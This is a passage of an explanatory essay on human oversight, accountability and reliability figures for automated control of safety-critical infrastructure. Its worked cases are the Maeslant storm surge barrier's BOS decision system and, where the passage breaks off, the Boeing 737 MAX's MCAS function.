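# Human oversight and accountability when algorithms control safety-critical infrastructure

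## Controllers, oversight and accountability: the basic ideas

Safety-critical infrastructure is shared equipment whose failure can kill people or cut off essential services, such as flood barriers, power grids, reactors, chemical plants, airliners and roads. Much of it runs under automatic control. A controller is a device or program that measures a process and acts on it to keep it in a wanted state. Many controllers act faster than people can, or without human approval. This usually works well, but it makes responsibility harder to assign, because often nobody is making a decision at the moment a valve shuts or a power line disconnects. People made the relevant choices earlier, and what happened is explained only afterwards.

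Much recent writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence, particularly learned controllers, which learn their rules from data or simulation. Most of the evidence about how people supervise machines comes from older controllers, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. A simple controller of this older kind is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### Controllers, protection systems and advice

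Picture a tank that supplies water to a plant. Users draw water out at varying rates, a valve lets water in, and the engineers want the level to stay at 2 metres. A sensor measures the level every second, and the controller sets the valve by a rule like this one:

valve opening (%) = 40 + 100 × (2 − measured level in metres)

At 2 metres the valve is 40% open, which matches the usual demand. When the level falls to 1.9 metres, the rule opens the valve to 50%, water flows in faster, and the valve closes back towards 40% as the level recovers. This is called feedback. Each action affects the next measurement, so the controller can respond to disturbances that nobody predicted. If demand rises permanently, however, the level settles a little below 2 metres, because the rule holds the valve more than 40% open only while the level is low. Engineers usually correct this by adding a term that accumulates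 past error. A learned controller could use the same sensor and valve in the same loop, with the formula replaced by perhaps several thousand trained numbers that no engineer can read as a rule.

Suppose the sensor's reading sticks at 1.9 metres. The valve then stays half open whatever the actual water level, and if people draw less water than the valve lets in, the tank overflows even though the controller is following its rule correctly. If the tank holds something dangerous, the plant therefore needs a protection system, a separate automatic system that shuts down or disconnects equipment when a measured value passes a set limit. Here it might be a second sensor at 2.8 metres that closes a second valve.

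The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes process control from protection systems in its technical guidance on control systems. Process control keeps a plant within its normal limits and exists mainly for economic reasons. A protection system, or "trip", acts when the plant leaves its safe limits. It should be independent of the controller, because a fault in a shared sensor, cable or power supply could disable both. HSE counts the failure of an ordinary controller among the causes of an accident and does not count the controller as a defence. A company may not claim that such a controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years).

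Advisory software has no connection to the valve. It displays a recommendation, and the operator, the person who supervises the process while it runs, decides whether to follow it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, doubts that this formal authority is enough to make the decision a human one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) argues that a process is in effect automated when people accept its output mainly because a machine produced it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. On this view, organisations whose staff lean heavily on recommendations should supervise the software as though it acted alone. This matters for learning systems because they entered industry largely as advisers. HSE's guidance, written while parts of the main international standard were still in draft, describes direct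 control by a learning system as novel and calls for a separate assessment of its risks.

### Who deliberates, who decides, who answers

If the tank held solvent instead of water and stood next to houses, somebody would have to weigh how high the level may go, whether a trip is worth the disruption it causes, and how much the neighbours' safety counts against the plant's output. This is deliberation, the weighing of reasons, evidence and interests before anyone chooses a controller or gives it authority. It can be thorough or hasty, and the neighbours may or may not take part, but most of it is over before the tank is first filled.

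The decision is harder to pin down because it is made more than once. A manager or a regulator approves the controller. The valve then moves thousands of times a day without further approval, while an operator decides, usually by doing nothing, to let it carry on. If solvent reaches the houses, someone must answer for it, and those who do may have had no part in the approval, let alone the deliberation. The operator on shift is the easiest to find and question, but the choice that mattered may have been made years earlier, when someone decided to do without the second sensor.

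### In the loop, on the loop, after the loop

Human oversight, in its broad sense, means all the ways people can monitor, correct, override or stop an automatic system, or review it before and after use. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Specialists classify oversight by the person's position relative to the control loop. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene. A person after the loop reads the logs or audits the results later.

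Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a person in the loop differs in kind from having a person on the loop. A system with a person in the loop cannot act without that person's approval, whereas one with a person on the loop would run the same without them until it needed correcting. They conclude that only the person on the loop provides oversight, and that someone who rubber-stamps every proposal is in the loop without overseeing anything. The second claim is surely right, but the first seems too strict for infrastructure, where an approver with the time and standing to refuse can be a real safeguard.

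Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, keep the wider usage and match each arrangement to a kind of work. Balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds is too fast for a person to intervene, so safety has to come from the design. A supervisor on the loop suits steady operation. When service is being restored after a failure, they want a person to approve each step, since a mistake could do major harm. They also describe a human "in command", who sets the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and whose judgement matters most in a crisis that the system wasn't trained for.

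An operator needs more than a post in the control room to oversee a system effectively. EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the operator needs a means to intervene, enough information to judge what the system is doing, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. An operator at the tank could have a stop button and a good display but still lack the authority to use them if managers punish every needless shutdown. People can also make things worse by intervening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a seminar of researchers in computing, law and psychology, includes this among the risks that good oversight has to reduce.

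How useful it is to review decisions after the event depends on how far people can undo the harm. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. A late correction is still quite useful in that setting, whereas a correction made after a flood helps only with the next storm.

### Control and oversight

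*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, two terms that laws and standards often blur. It defines control as operational measures, applied in advance or in real time, that are meant to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and is meant to detect and correct failures and give people a reason to avoid future ones. In the plant with the tank, the valve rule and the trip are control, while the yearly audit and the accident inquiry are oversight. If an auditor finds that the trip is broken, somebody still has to repair it or stop the plant, so preventive oversight always depends on a control.

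Control requires either a person who can judge the situation quickly enough or limits defined beforehand. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a car engine, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise but is safe because engineers understand the system well enough to write down its limits. A specification is a precise statement of what a controller must do and must never do. When engineers cannot write a full specification, they can still impose an authority limit, a fixed bound on the controller's actions that something outside the controller enforces. A cage around an industrial robot is a crude example.

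The line between control and oversight is not perfectly clear. Manheim and Homewood also speak of "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system in real time and triggers a control, and many readers would call that control. They concede that an inspector at the end of a production line counts as external oversight or as part of the control system, depending on where management draws the boundary. Even so, a company that claims to supervise a system should name the particular risk, show how people would detect the failure, and show what they could do about it in the time available. Nobody can judge these things from the bare statement that there is a human in the loop.

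### Accountability, liability and blame

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which one party, the actor, must explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a parliament, a court, an inspectorate, a professional body or, more loosely, the public affected. Bovens proposed this definition because he thought the word was being used for every sort of good intention.

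Under this definition, publishing the tank's data is transparency, but it is not accountability if no particular forum examines the data and asks questions about them. Consulting the neighbours before construction is not accountability either, because it informs a future decision rather than examining past conduct. Bovens does accept that people who expect questions later tend to behave better now. The actor need only face possible consequences, such as a fine, a minister's resignation or an unpleasant television appearance. The forum may also approve what the actor did.

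Large organisations make accountability harder because so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens and others call this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or trace each person's own contribution. The last approach is the fairest to individuals but takes by far the most work, and it is harder when different groups design, install, own and maintain a controller.

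Liability is narrower. It is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, which is one form that consequences can take, and it can arise without fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. Blame is a moral judgement that someone acted badly. Accountability, liability and blame often occur separately. An operating company can be liable for a spill that was nobody's fault, and an engineer can deserve blame without being liable. A company can also discharge its liability by settling a claim privately, without explaining anything to anyone. Manheim and Homewood argue against undisclosed accidents and no-fault settlements partly because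 other firms learn nothing from them.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that a learning machine can do harm for which it would not be fair to hold anyone responsible.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.
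2. Ordinary machines fit this principle. The manual describes what the machine will do and so hands control to its user, who answers for normal operation. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rule in response to its surroundings. The manufacturer can neither predict nor avert a particular action, and errors are part of how the machine learns.
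4. The user often cannot step in either, because the machine has better information or acts too fast.
5. For some actions of such machines, then, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility justly.
6. Society will not give these machines up, so the gap will remain until morality and law find some way to deal with it.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The maker can show that the learning method was sound and that waiting times fell overall, but could not have foreseen this particular wait.

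The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in service. If engineers freeze a learned controller before they install it, they can at least test the version that will run, even if they cannot read it. Step 4, however, does not depend on learning. Matthias's examples include the computer that controls a nuclear power plant, and a fixed-rule controller can just as easily act too fast for its operator to keep up. For most of the paper, he also does not separate moral responsibility from liability. This makes the gap look wider than it is, because the law can make a company pay without proof that it had control.

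The most common reply is that somebody chose to switch the machine on. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this reply to a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The commander could have left the weapon off, and the person would not have been killed without the decision to activate it, so the condition of control is met after all. Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He allows in one footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warning of their dangers, and in another that society as a whole sometimes decides to accept a risky technology for its benefits.

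The reply identifies a person, but that person controlled the decision to run a risk, and running a risk is not always wrong. If the evidence for safety was good and the accident was bad luck, it seems unfair to blame whoever decided to deploy the system, but it is fair to ask them what they knew and why they thought it was enough. The reply therefore works much better for accountability than for blame, and it makes the deliberation before deployment the main thing to examine.

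Like Matthias, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tie responsibility to control, and they ask how to prevent the responsibility gap. They set two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons that they extend to civilian systems such as automated cars.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change if either did. They illustrate the failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. The tank with the stuck sensor fails in the same way, because its controller responds to a reading that no longer depends on the water. The system can also track the reasons of people other than the operator,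 such as designers or legislators. An automated car, for example, arguably should follow traffic laws over its passenger's whims.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink. The condition is not met when no single person has both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a gap in responsibility even though everyone acted in good faith.

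Neither condition can be verified with a routine technical test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that whose reasons are relevant, and how reliably the system must respond to them, are moral and political questions. A system can also meet both conditions while serving a bad purpose.

### Putting numbers on failure

Engineers measure the reliability of a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function does not work when it is needed. This measure applies to equipment that acts no more than about once a year. For equipment in constant use, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead.

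Suppose the solvent tank's controller fails badly enough to need the trip once in ten years. If the trip fails on 1 demand in 100, the tank overflows on average once in 1,000 years. If it fails on 1 in 10,000, the average is once in 100,000 years. Both rates are low for a single tank, but a country with a thousand such tanks would average one overflow a year in the first case and one a century in the second. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If a lightning strike can disable the controller and the trip together, overflows will be more frequent than this calculation predicts.

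The international standard IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands, and SIL 2 allows at most one in 100.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between overflows, with one demand in ten years |
|---|---|---|
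| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

HSE's guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. A company may claim a rate of 1 in 100 at best, and only if it has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A requirement of 1 in 10,000 is therefore a hundred times stricter than the best rate a company may claim for a person. This comparison is relevant to the Maeslant storm surge barrier in the Netherlands, where the designers chose a computer over human decision-makers.

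The figure also depends on maintenance. A trip sits idle until a demand or a test, so it can break without anyone noticing. HSE explains in its guidance to inspectors that the probability of a hidden fault therefore rises until somebody finds and repairs it. Engineers quote the average probability between tests, which is roughly the rate of hidden dangerous faults multiplied by half the test interval. With one such fault every 50 years and a test every year, the average is 1 in 100. Monthly tests reduce it to about 1 in 1,200. A maintenance manager who drops the tests therefore makes the plant less safe, even if its design stays the same.

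Calculations like these suit parts that wear out or break at random. A programming error is present from the start and appears whenever the right conditions occur, so for such errors HSE's guidance relies on disciplined design and checking, and on using different technology for systems that back each other up. Testing alone can rarely establish that a system is reliable enough. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. A device that faces one real demand in a decade will never reach that many in service, so its estimated failure probability has to come from component data, simulations and the analyst's assumptions.

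## The Maeslant storm surge barrier: a computer chosen over human decision-makers

The Maeslant barrier is a pair of floating gates near Hook of Holland in the Netherlands. It spans the Nieuwe Waterweg, the canal that connects the port of Rotterdam with the North Sea. Each gate is 210 metres long and 22 metres high. In normal weather the gates rest in docks on opposite banks and ships pass between them. When a storm threatens to drive the sea inland, a computer closes the gates without needing human approval. About two million people live in the area behind the barrier.

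After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Dutch government planned to raise its dikes to a standard of one flood in 10,000 years and to dam the sea inlets of the south-west. By 1986 the dams were finished and the open waterway to Rotterdam was the weak point. Strengthening the dikes there instead of building a barrier would have taken decades of work in the historic centres of Rotterdam and Dordrecht, according to *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. *Maeslant Barrier*, a web page by Rijkswaterstaat, the national agency that runs the main waterways and flood defences, describes how an independent committee consulted the city and the water authority and compared four barrier options on cost, building time, the economy and the landscape. The page does not list who or what would decide to close the gates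 among the committee's criteria. That question seems to have gone to engineers, who treated it as a matter of failure rates.

### From a forecast to a closed gate

The barrier is run by a computer system called BOS, a Dutch abbreviation for "decision and support system". It combines weather forecasts with measured water levels and river flow, and the IT company CGI reports that it recalculates the expected levels at Rotterdam and Dordrecht every ten minutes. BOS starts a closure when it predicts that the water will rise above 3.0 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht. Both heights are measured from NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is roughly mean sea level. BOS has to act on a prediction because a closure takes hours to prepare. The port must stop its ships, and the gates must float before they can move.

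The Nieuwe Waterweg is a major outlet of the Rhine, so a closed barrier holds back river water as well as the sea. If the Rhine carries more than 6,000 cubic metres per second, BOS times the closure for the turn of the tide at low water, which leaves room behind the gates for river water.

BOS sends commands for each phase of the closure to a second system, BesW, which controls the pumps, valves and dock doors. BesW sends commands to a third system, BesL, which drives the locomobile, the machine that pushes a gate into the waterway. Each bank has its own BesW and BesL. The docks fill with water so that the gates float, the dock doors open, the locomobiles push the gates out, and water runs into the hollow gates until they sink to the bottom. The control system reports each finished step to BOS, which then gives the next command. BOS also commands the Hartel barrier, a smaller barrier on a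 nearby canal.

Like the trip on the solvent tank, the barrier stands idle until an emergency. But a trip usually has a safe default position, such as a closed valve, and the barrier has none.

### Why the designers removed the human decision

*Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999), written by people who worked on the software, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. It says the barrier had to be as reliable as a dike. The designers' failure analysis put the human failure rate at about 1 in 1,000 for a task as complex as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it. The software's chance of failing to close the barrier when necessary had to stay below 1 in 10,000, and its chance of failing to reopen it below 1 in 100,000. *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, a later paper by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak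 and colleagues, with co-authors from Rijkswaterstaat, gives 1 in 100,000 for both errors. Under either set of limits, the software's permitted failure rate was at least ten times lower than the rate the designers estimated for people.

The human figure of 1 in 1,000 was, if anything, generous, since it is ten times better than the best rate HSE lets a company claim for an operator. The software figure of 1 in 10,000 is weaker because it was a target for a program that nobody had written yet, while the human figure was an estimate of how people perform. The argument for automation works only if the finished program meets the target, and no test could show that it does. CGI estimates that such a test would take 2,000 years or more.

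If the gates stay open in a severe storm, the sea floods low-lying parts of Rotterdam. The target for opening is stricter because gates that stay shut afterwards can cause a flood and also leave the city without a barrier for the next storm. The Rhine keeps flowing, so water rises behind the gates and can flood the land from the river side. Once that water stands higher than the sea, its pressure can destroy the barrier. A needless closure also halts shipping, which Chaudron and colleagues estimated would cost millions of guilders, the Dutch currency of the time. Closing early and staying closed is therefore not a safe choice for a cautious official.

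An official deciding whether to close the barrier would have to weigh the certain and immediately visible cost of halting the port against a flood that is only forecast. If the official closes the barrier and the water stops 20 centimetres short of the limit, the closure looks like an expensive mistake. Chaudron and colleagues argue from error rates and do not discuss this kind of pressure, but there is some sign that it exists. A Rijkswaterstaat expert told Waasdorp that ships or port authorities can delay a closure for economic reasons, and the thesis puts the chance of this in a real storm surge at about 1 in 1,000, though that number is a rough judgement.

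A fixed threshold of 3.0 metres settles when to close the barrier before any particular ship is waiting. Somebody still had to judge how much disruption to the port a given flood risk justifies, but they did so when setting the threshold, and nobody has to do it again during a storm. The designers removed the human decision because they expected people to get it wrong too often. Speed, the usual reason for automating a safety function, played little part here because a closure takes most of a day, which gives a person ample time to think.

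### Specifying and checking BOS

The software company CMG built BOS in three years, with about 25 person-years of work, and the system came into full operation in October 1998. The targets put BOS in the highest safety integrity level, for which the draft international standard strongly recommended formal methods. These methods describe a program in mathematical notation, precisely enough that people or software can check the description for errors.

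CMG used two notations, Z and Promela. Z, which is based on set theory and logic, describes each function by stating what must be true before and after it runs. In a simplified example, a function might require that the docks are full before it runs and that a command to open the dock doors has been sent by the time it finishes. Promela describes how programs running at the same time exchange messages. A tool called Spin checks the possible orders of events in a Promela model for faults such as deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever. A deadlock in BOS could leave the gates in their docks even if every component behaved as its programmer intended.

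Most of the benefit came early, when the engineers translated the specification from ordinary language into mathematics. This exposed many ambiguities and omissions, and it revealed more errors than checking the finished formal text did. The tool for Z caught wrong types and undeclared variables, but the engineers had to read the text laboriously by hand to find cases missing from the specification. Spin struggled with larger models because the number of possible situations grows very rapidly as parts are added.

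The team wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification, and programmers then wrote 450,000 lines of code from it by hand. They did not completely prove any line of it correct. The team applied its strictest level of checking only to the design of very small parts of the system. Most project members believed that formal methods had made BOS better. They may well be right, but the paper's evidence consists of interviews with those same people and includes no measurements.

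Researchers later compared the code of one BOS component, "Determine Excessive Water Level", with its Z specification and found some discrepancies. Goorden and colleagues point to a larger omission. The module they call the BOS script, which contains all the rules on when and how to operate the barrier, was never formally specified, although much of the system around it was. Its rules were written as ordinary text.

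### The 2025 model of BesW

Formal methods have improved since the 1990s, and Rijkswaterstaat, which now has to replace the barrier's control software, wants complete and correct formal descriptions of what the new software must do. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is possible for BesW. Rijkswaterstaat's design document describes the system in 15,000 lines of low-level control code. The agency treats this document as authoritative, although nobody had formally checked it. The researchers translated it into about 5,000 lines of mCRL2, a language for modelling systems whose parts act at the same time. The resulting model can reach about 500 trillion states.

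They then wrote 40 properties that the system should have, drawing on the document, their own understanding and conversations with barrier experts. One property states that the process of opening a dock door finishes if and only if at least two of the door's switches indicate that it is open. For each property, a program checked whether any behaviour of the model could violate it. This technique, called model checking, covers every sequence of events the model allows, whereas a test tries only one. No property took longer than forty minutes to check.

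Thirty-six properties held immediately, and three held after the researchers reworded them. Barrier experts had made one of those three false on purpose, by leaving out the condition that a dock door must be closed before its catch fastens, and the check exposed the error. The last property, that the dock pumps stay off whenever BesL signals that a gate is badly positioned, could not be made to hold. The designers had dropped this function, which remained only in an older specification, so the mistake was in the experts' expectations and not in the barrier. However, the modelling uncovered a fault in the current design document. When pumps break down, the document allows more of the remaining pumps to run than the electricity supply can support.

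This is much stronger evidence than CMG could produce for BOS, but it has limits. The researchers used a representative set of water levels, left out some combinations of failed pumps and valves, and did not model the data protocol between BesW and BOS. They also verified a model of the design document, which the program on the barrier's computers may not match. Visscher's earlier *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software* did the same for BesL, whose description runs to more than 500 pages. Visscher drew 17 properties from the documents, and four proved false because the functional description contained errors.

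Rijkswaterstaat has declared the BesW model confidential for national security reasons, presumably because exact details of the pumps, valves and fault responses would be useful to an attacker. The 40 properties the researchers checked are public, so people outside the agency and its partners can argue that something is missing from the list. But they cannot repeat the check, and must take the strongest evidence about the barrier's software on trust.

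### The people in the control room

Although the designers took the decision away from people, Rijkswaterstaat keeps a team at the barrier whenever it expects flooding. The barrier first closed in a real storm on 8 November 2007. H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), a report in a Dutch water journal, describes a computer-run operation with nearly twenty specialists on site. One team monitored the water, another monitored the equipment, and a third was there to make decisions. The specialists could switch to manual control at any point. BOS itself summons the team, and the threshold for doing so was then a water level of 2.60 metres at Rotterdam.

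The clearest record of this arrangement at work comes from Storm Pia on 21 December 2023, which brought the first automatic closure at the normal closing level since the barrier's completion in 1997. *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official storm report (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), includes an account by the leader of the closure. BOS paged the team at about 01:00, and everyone was in place two hours later, when its projected closing time was 20:10. The port received a first warning at 12:10 and a request to stop traffic at 16:30, and the signals for ships turned red at 18:30. The gates moved out at 20:10, as planned, and were on the bottom by about 21:30.

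At around 02:00 the river behind the gates rose above the level of the falling sea, the situation that had made the designers so strict about opening. The gates were afloat by 04:00 and back in their docks half an hour later. BOS controlled the whole closure. The team was there to step in if BOS broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but the team did not need to.

That day's forecasts might have made the decision uncomfortable for a person. At 10:00 the official forecast for Rotterdam was 3.00 metres, exactly the closing level. Elsewhere along the coast, forecasts for that storm were up to 58 centimetres too high. An official who knew how inaccurate such forecasts can be would have had a defensible reason to wait for the next one. But the sea at Hook of Holland peaked at 3.13 metres, 3 centimetres above the forecast there.

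One successful closure is weak evidence of reliability. By the reasoning in the previous section, showing with 95% confidence that the barrier fails no more than once in 100 closures would take about 300 closures in a row without a failure. Rijkswaterstaat holds one full test closure a year, and before 2023, storms had closed the barrier only in 2007 and 2018. Any figure for its reliability must therefore come mainly from calculation, and people play a larger part in that calculation than the word "automatic" suggests.

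### How human recovery enters the calculation

Dutch law limits the Maeslant barrier to 1 failure in 100 closures and the Hartel barrier to 1 in 10. These limits matter for accountability because, if the gates stayed open in a storm, an inquiry would have no decision by an official on shift to examine. It could instead ask Rijkswaterstaat and the responsible minister whether the barrier had met its limit before the storm and how they knew.

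Rijkswaterstaat estimates the failure probability with a fault tree. Analysts start from the barrier failing to close and work backwards through the possible causes to single faults, such as a broken pump or a program error. From the tree, software derives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that would prevent closure. For each combination, analysts consider whether the team could still close the barrier, for instance by operating a dock door by hand. If so, they multiply the probability of the combination by the probability that the team fails to carry out that action. These human error probabilities come from a model called OPSCHEP.

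The following figures are invented to show the effect.

| Invented combination of faults | Chance per closure | Chance that people fail to rescue it | Chance after human recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock door controls fail | 0.020 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Pump controls fail | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Mains power and emergency generator both fail | 0.001 | no rescue possible | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.031 | | 0.004 |

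Without people, this imaginary barrier fails about once in 32 closures, which exceeds the legal limit. With them, it fails once in 250 and complies. This result depends on the assumed human error rate of 1 in 10. If people erred 3 times in 10, the same machines would fail once in 100 closures, exactly the limit, and any higher error rate would break it. The table also treats the two rescues as separate attempts, but the same tired team might have to make both on the same night.

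The error rate that disqualified people in the 1990s, one failure in 1,000 closures, would use up only a tenth of the failures that the law now allows for the whole barrier. The designers may still have been right, since the gates, pumps and power supply may already account for most of that allowance. But their case depended on the demand for dike-like reliability, a much stricter standard than the present law.

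### Doubts about the figures

Waasdorp's thesis examines how reliable the real version of this calculation is. Its most important finding for human oversight is that nobody has checked the human error probabilities against the performance of the barrier's own team. They come from assumptions, expert judgement and a handbook of error rates used in the nuclear industry. The armed forces and nuclear plants, by contrast, check such figures against drills and records of actual errors.

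To estimate how much operator training matters, Waasdorp assumed a present failure probability of 0.01, equal to the legal limit, and recalculated it for different levels of training. It fell to 0.004 with highly trained operators and rose to 0.09, or about 1 failure in 11 closures, with badly trained ones. These results are indicative only, as Waasdorp says in the thesis. The starting value is an assumption, and the method scales the entire failure probability with human error, including failures that no operator could fix. Still, it is hard to dispute that better training lowers the probability of failure, and the barrier's compliance with the law may depend on how well about twenty people perform a task that they almost never have to do for real.

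Other doubts concern the fault tree itself. Some of its software failure rates come from an outdated estimation method, and one person maintains the whole model. Analysts add the human actions afterwards, so the tree alone does not show which faults remain dangerous once people have responded. According to Waasdorp, Rijkswaterstaat acknowledged in its 2022 statutory assessment that outsiders could not verify the analysis because its assumptions, data and methods were not transparent enough.

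Waasdorp also asked experts which risks the calculation leaves out. Four gave full answers, which differed widely. Several worried that the barrier has never faced a storm as severe as those it was built for. One argued, contrary to the original designers, that human decisions make a successful closure more likely. Maintenance errors pose a different kind of risk. In one case, technicians serviced a water pump but did not test it afterwards, and nobody found the fault until the barrier needed the pump. A team watching BOS on the night of a storm cannot prevent such mistakes, because they happen long before it.

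### Replacing software that few people understand

Control hardware wears out faster than a flood barrier. In 2020 Rijkswaterstaat began a project to replace the hardware and software that control the Hartel barrier and the Maeslant barrier's locomobiles, with a budget of about 32 million euros including fifteen years of maintenance. The minister of infrastructure asked the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, the government's advisory board on IT projects, to review the plan. Its *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023) concluded that the approach was needlessly risky.

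The board found no technical reason to replace the software. It could not trace any of the roughly 2,100 incidents at the barriers in twelve years to an error in the existing programs. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because the board obtained only a small part of the log files. It also does not apply to BOS, which the review did not cover. The board argued that new software would have to build up the same record from the start. Yet Rijkswaterstaat had never examined moving the old programs to new hardware. Its standard purchasing rules had shaped the plan more than the reliability of these particular barriers had.

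The review also found that knowledge about the old software had been lost. To let new suppliers compete for the contract, Rijkswaterstaat had commissioned a reconstruction of what the software does. The reconstruction left 15 questions about the Hartel controls and 77 about BesL that could not be answered from the documents. The answers were in the program code, but after more than a year it was still unclear which parts of the BesL code Rijkswaterstaat was allowed to give to a new supplier. The automated test environment did not follow the reconstruction, so a new program could behave differently from the old one and still pass its tests.

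The board advised Rijkswaterstaat to obtain the rights to the code and to keep the software unless closer analysis showed it was not reliable enough. By then the agency had paused the tender. Accountability worked here before any accident, because an outside body questioned the agency's reasons and reported to the minister while there was still time to change the plan.

BOS has a related problem. Its specifications exist, but Goorden and colleagues report that Rijkswaterstaat's industrial partners no longer know enough Z and Promela, the formal languages meant to remove ambiguity, to understand them fully. As a possible replacement, Goorden's team rewrote part of the BOS script in a newer formal method, using 19 component models and 95 requirements. Their main difficulty was that the old text listed the steps of a closure without the reasons for their order.

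The text appeared to require the harbour control centre to confirm a message before BOS could start to fill the docks, so the researchers recorded this as a requirement. Experts on BOS corrected them. BOS may start without the confirmation, and if none arrives within a set time, it issues a warning and continues. Under the researchers' first reading, the port could have held up a closure by failing to reply. They could settle the question only because people who knew the answer were still available.

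## The Boeing 737 MAX: approval that relied on the pilots as a safeguard

The designers of the Maeslant barrier took a decision away from people because they expected people to get it wrong too often. By contrast, Boeing and its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepted an automatic flight control on the 737 MAX airliner that a single faulty sensor could set off, because they expected pilots to notice and stop it within seconds. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

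### What MCAS did

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines to save fuel and found in tests that they tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. To counter the engines' effect, Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose tilt helps hold the nose up or down. Pilots call adjusting this tilt "trimming".

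The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the country's accident investigator, describes the original rule:

1. While the pilots flew by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS compared the measured angle of attack with a threshold that depended on speed.
2. If the reading was above the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down.
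3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

MCAS stops pushing the nose down once the sensor reads a lower angle, so if the sensor sticks at a high value, MCAS keeps pushing. The MAX had a sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time and could not detect when they disagreed. A separate cockpit alert was supposed to warn of a disagreement, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* found that the alert did not work on most of the fleet and that Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning of the fault. Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Its tone is prosecutorial, but it rests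 on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen formal interviews.

The pilots' last resort was a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. The crew then has to turn a wheel by hand to trim the aircraft.

### How a mild function became a strong one

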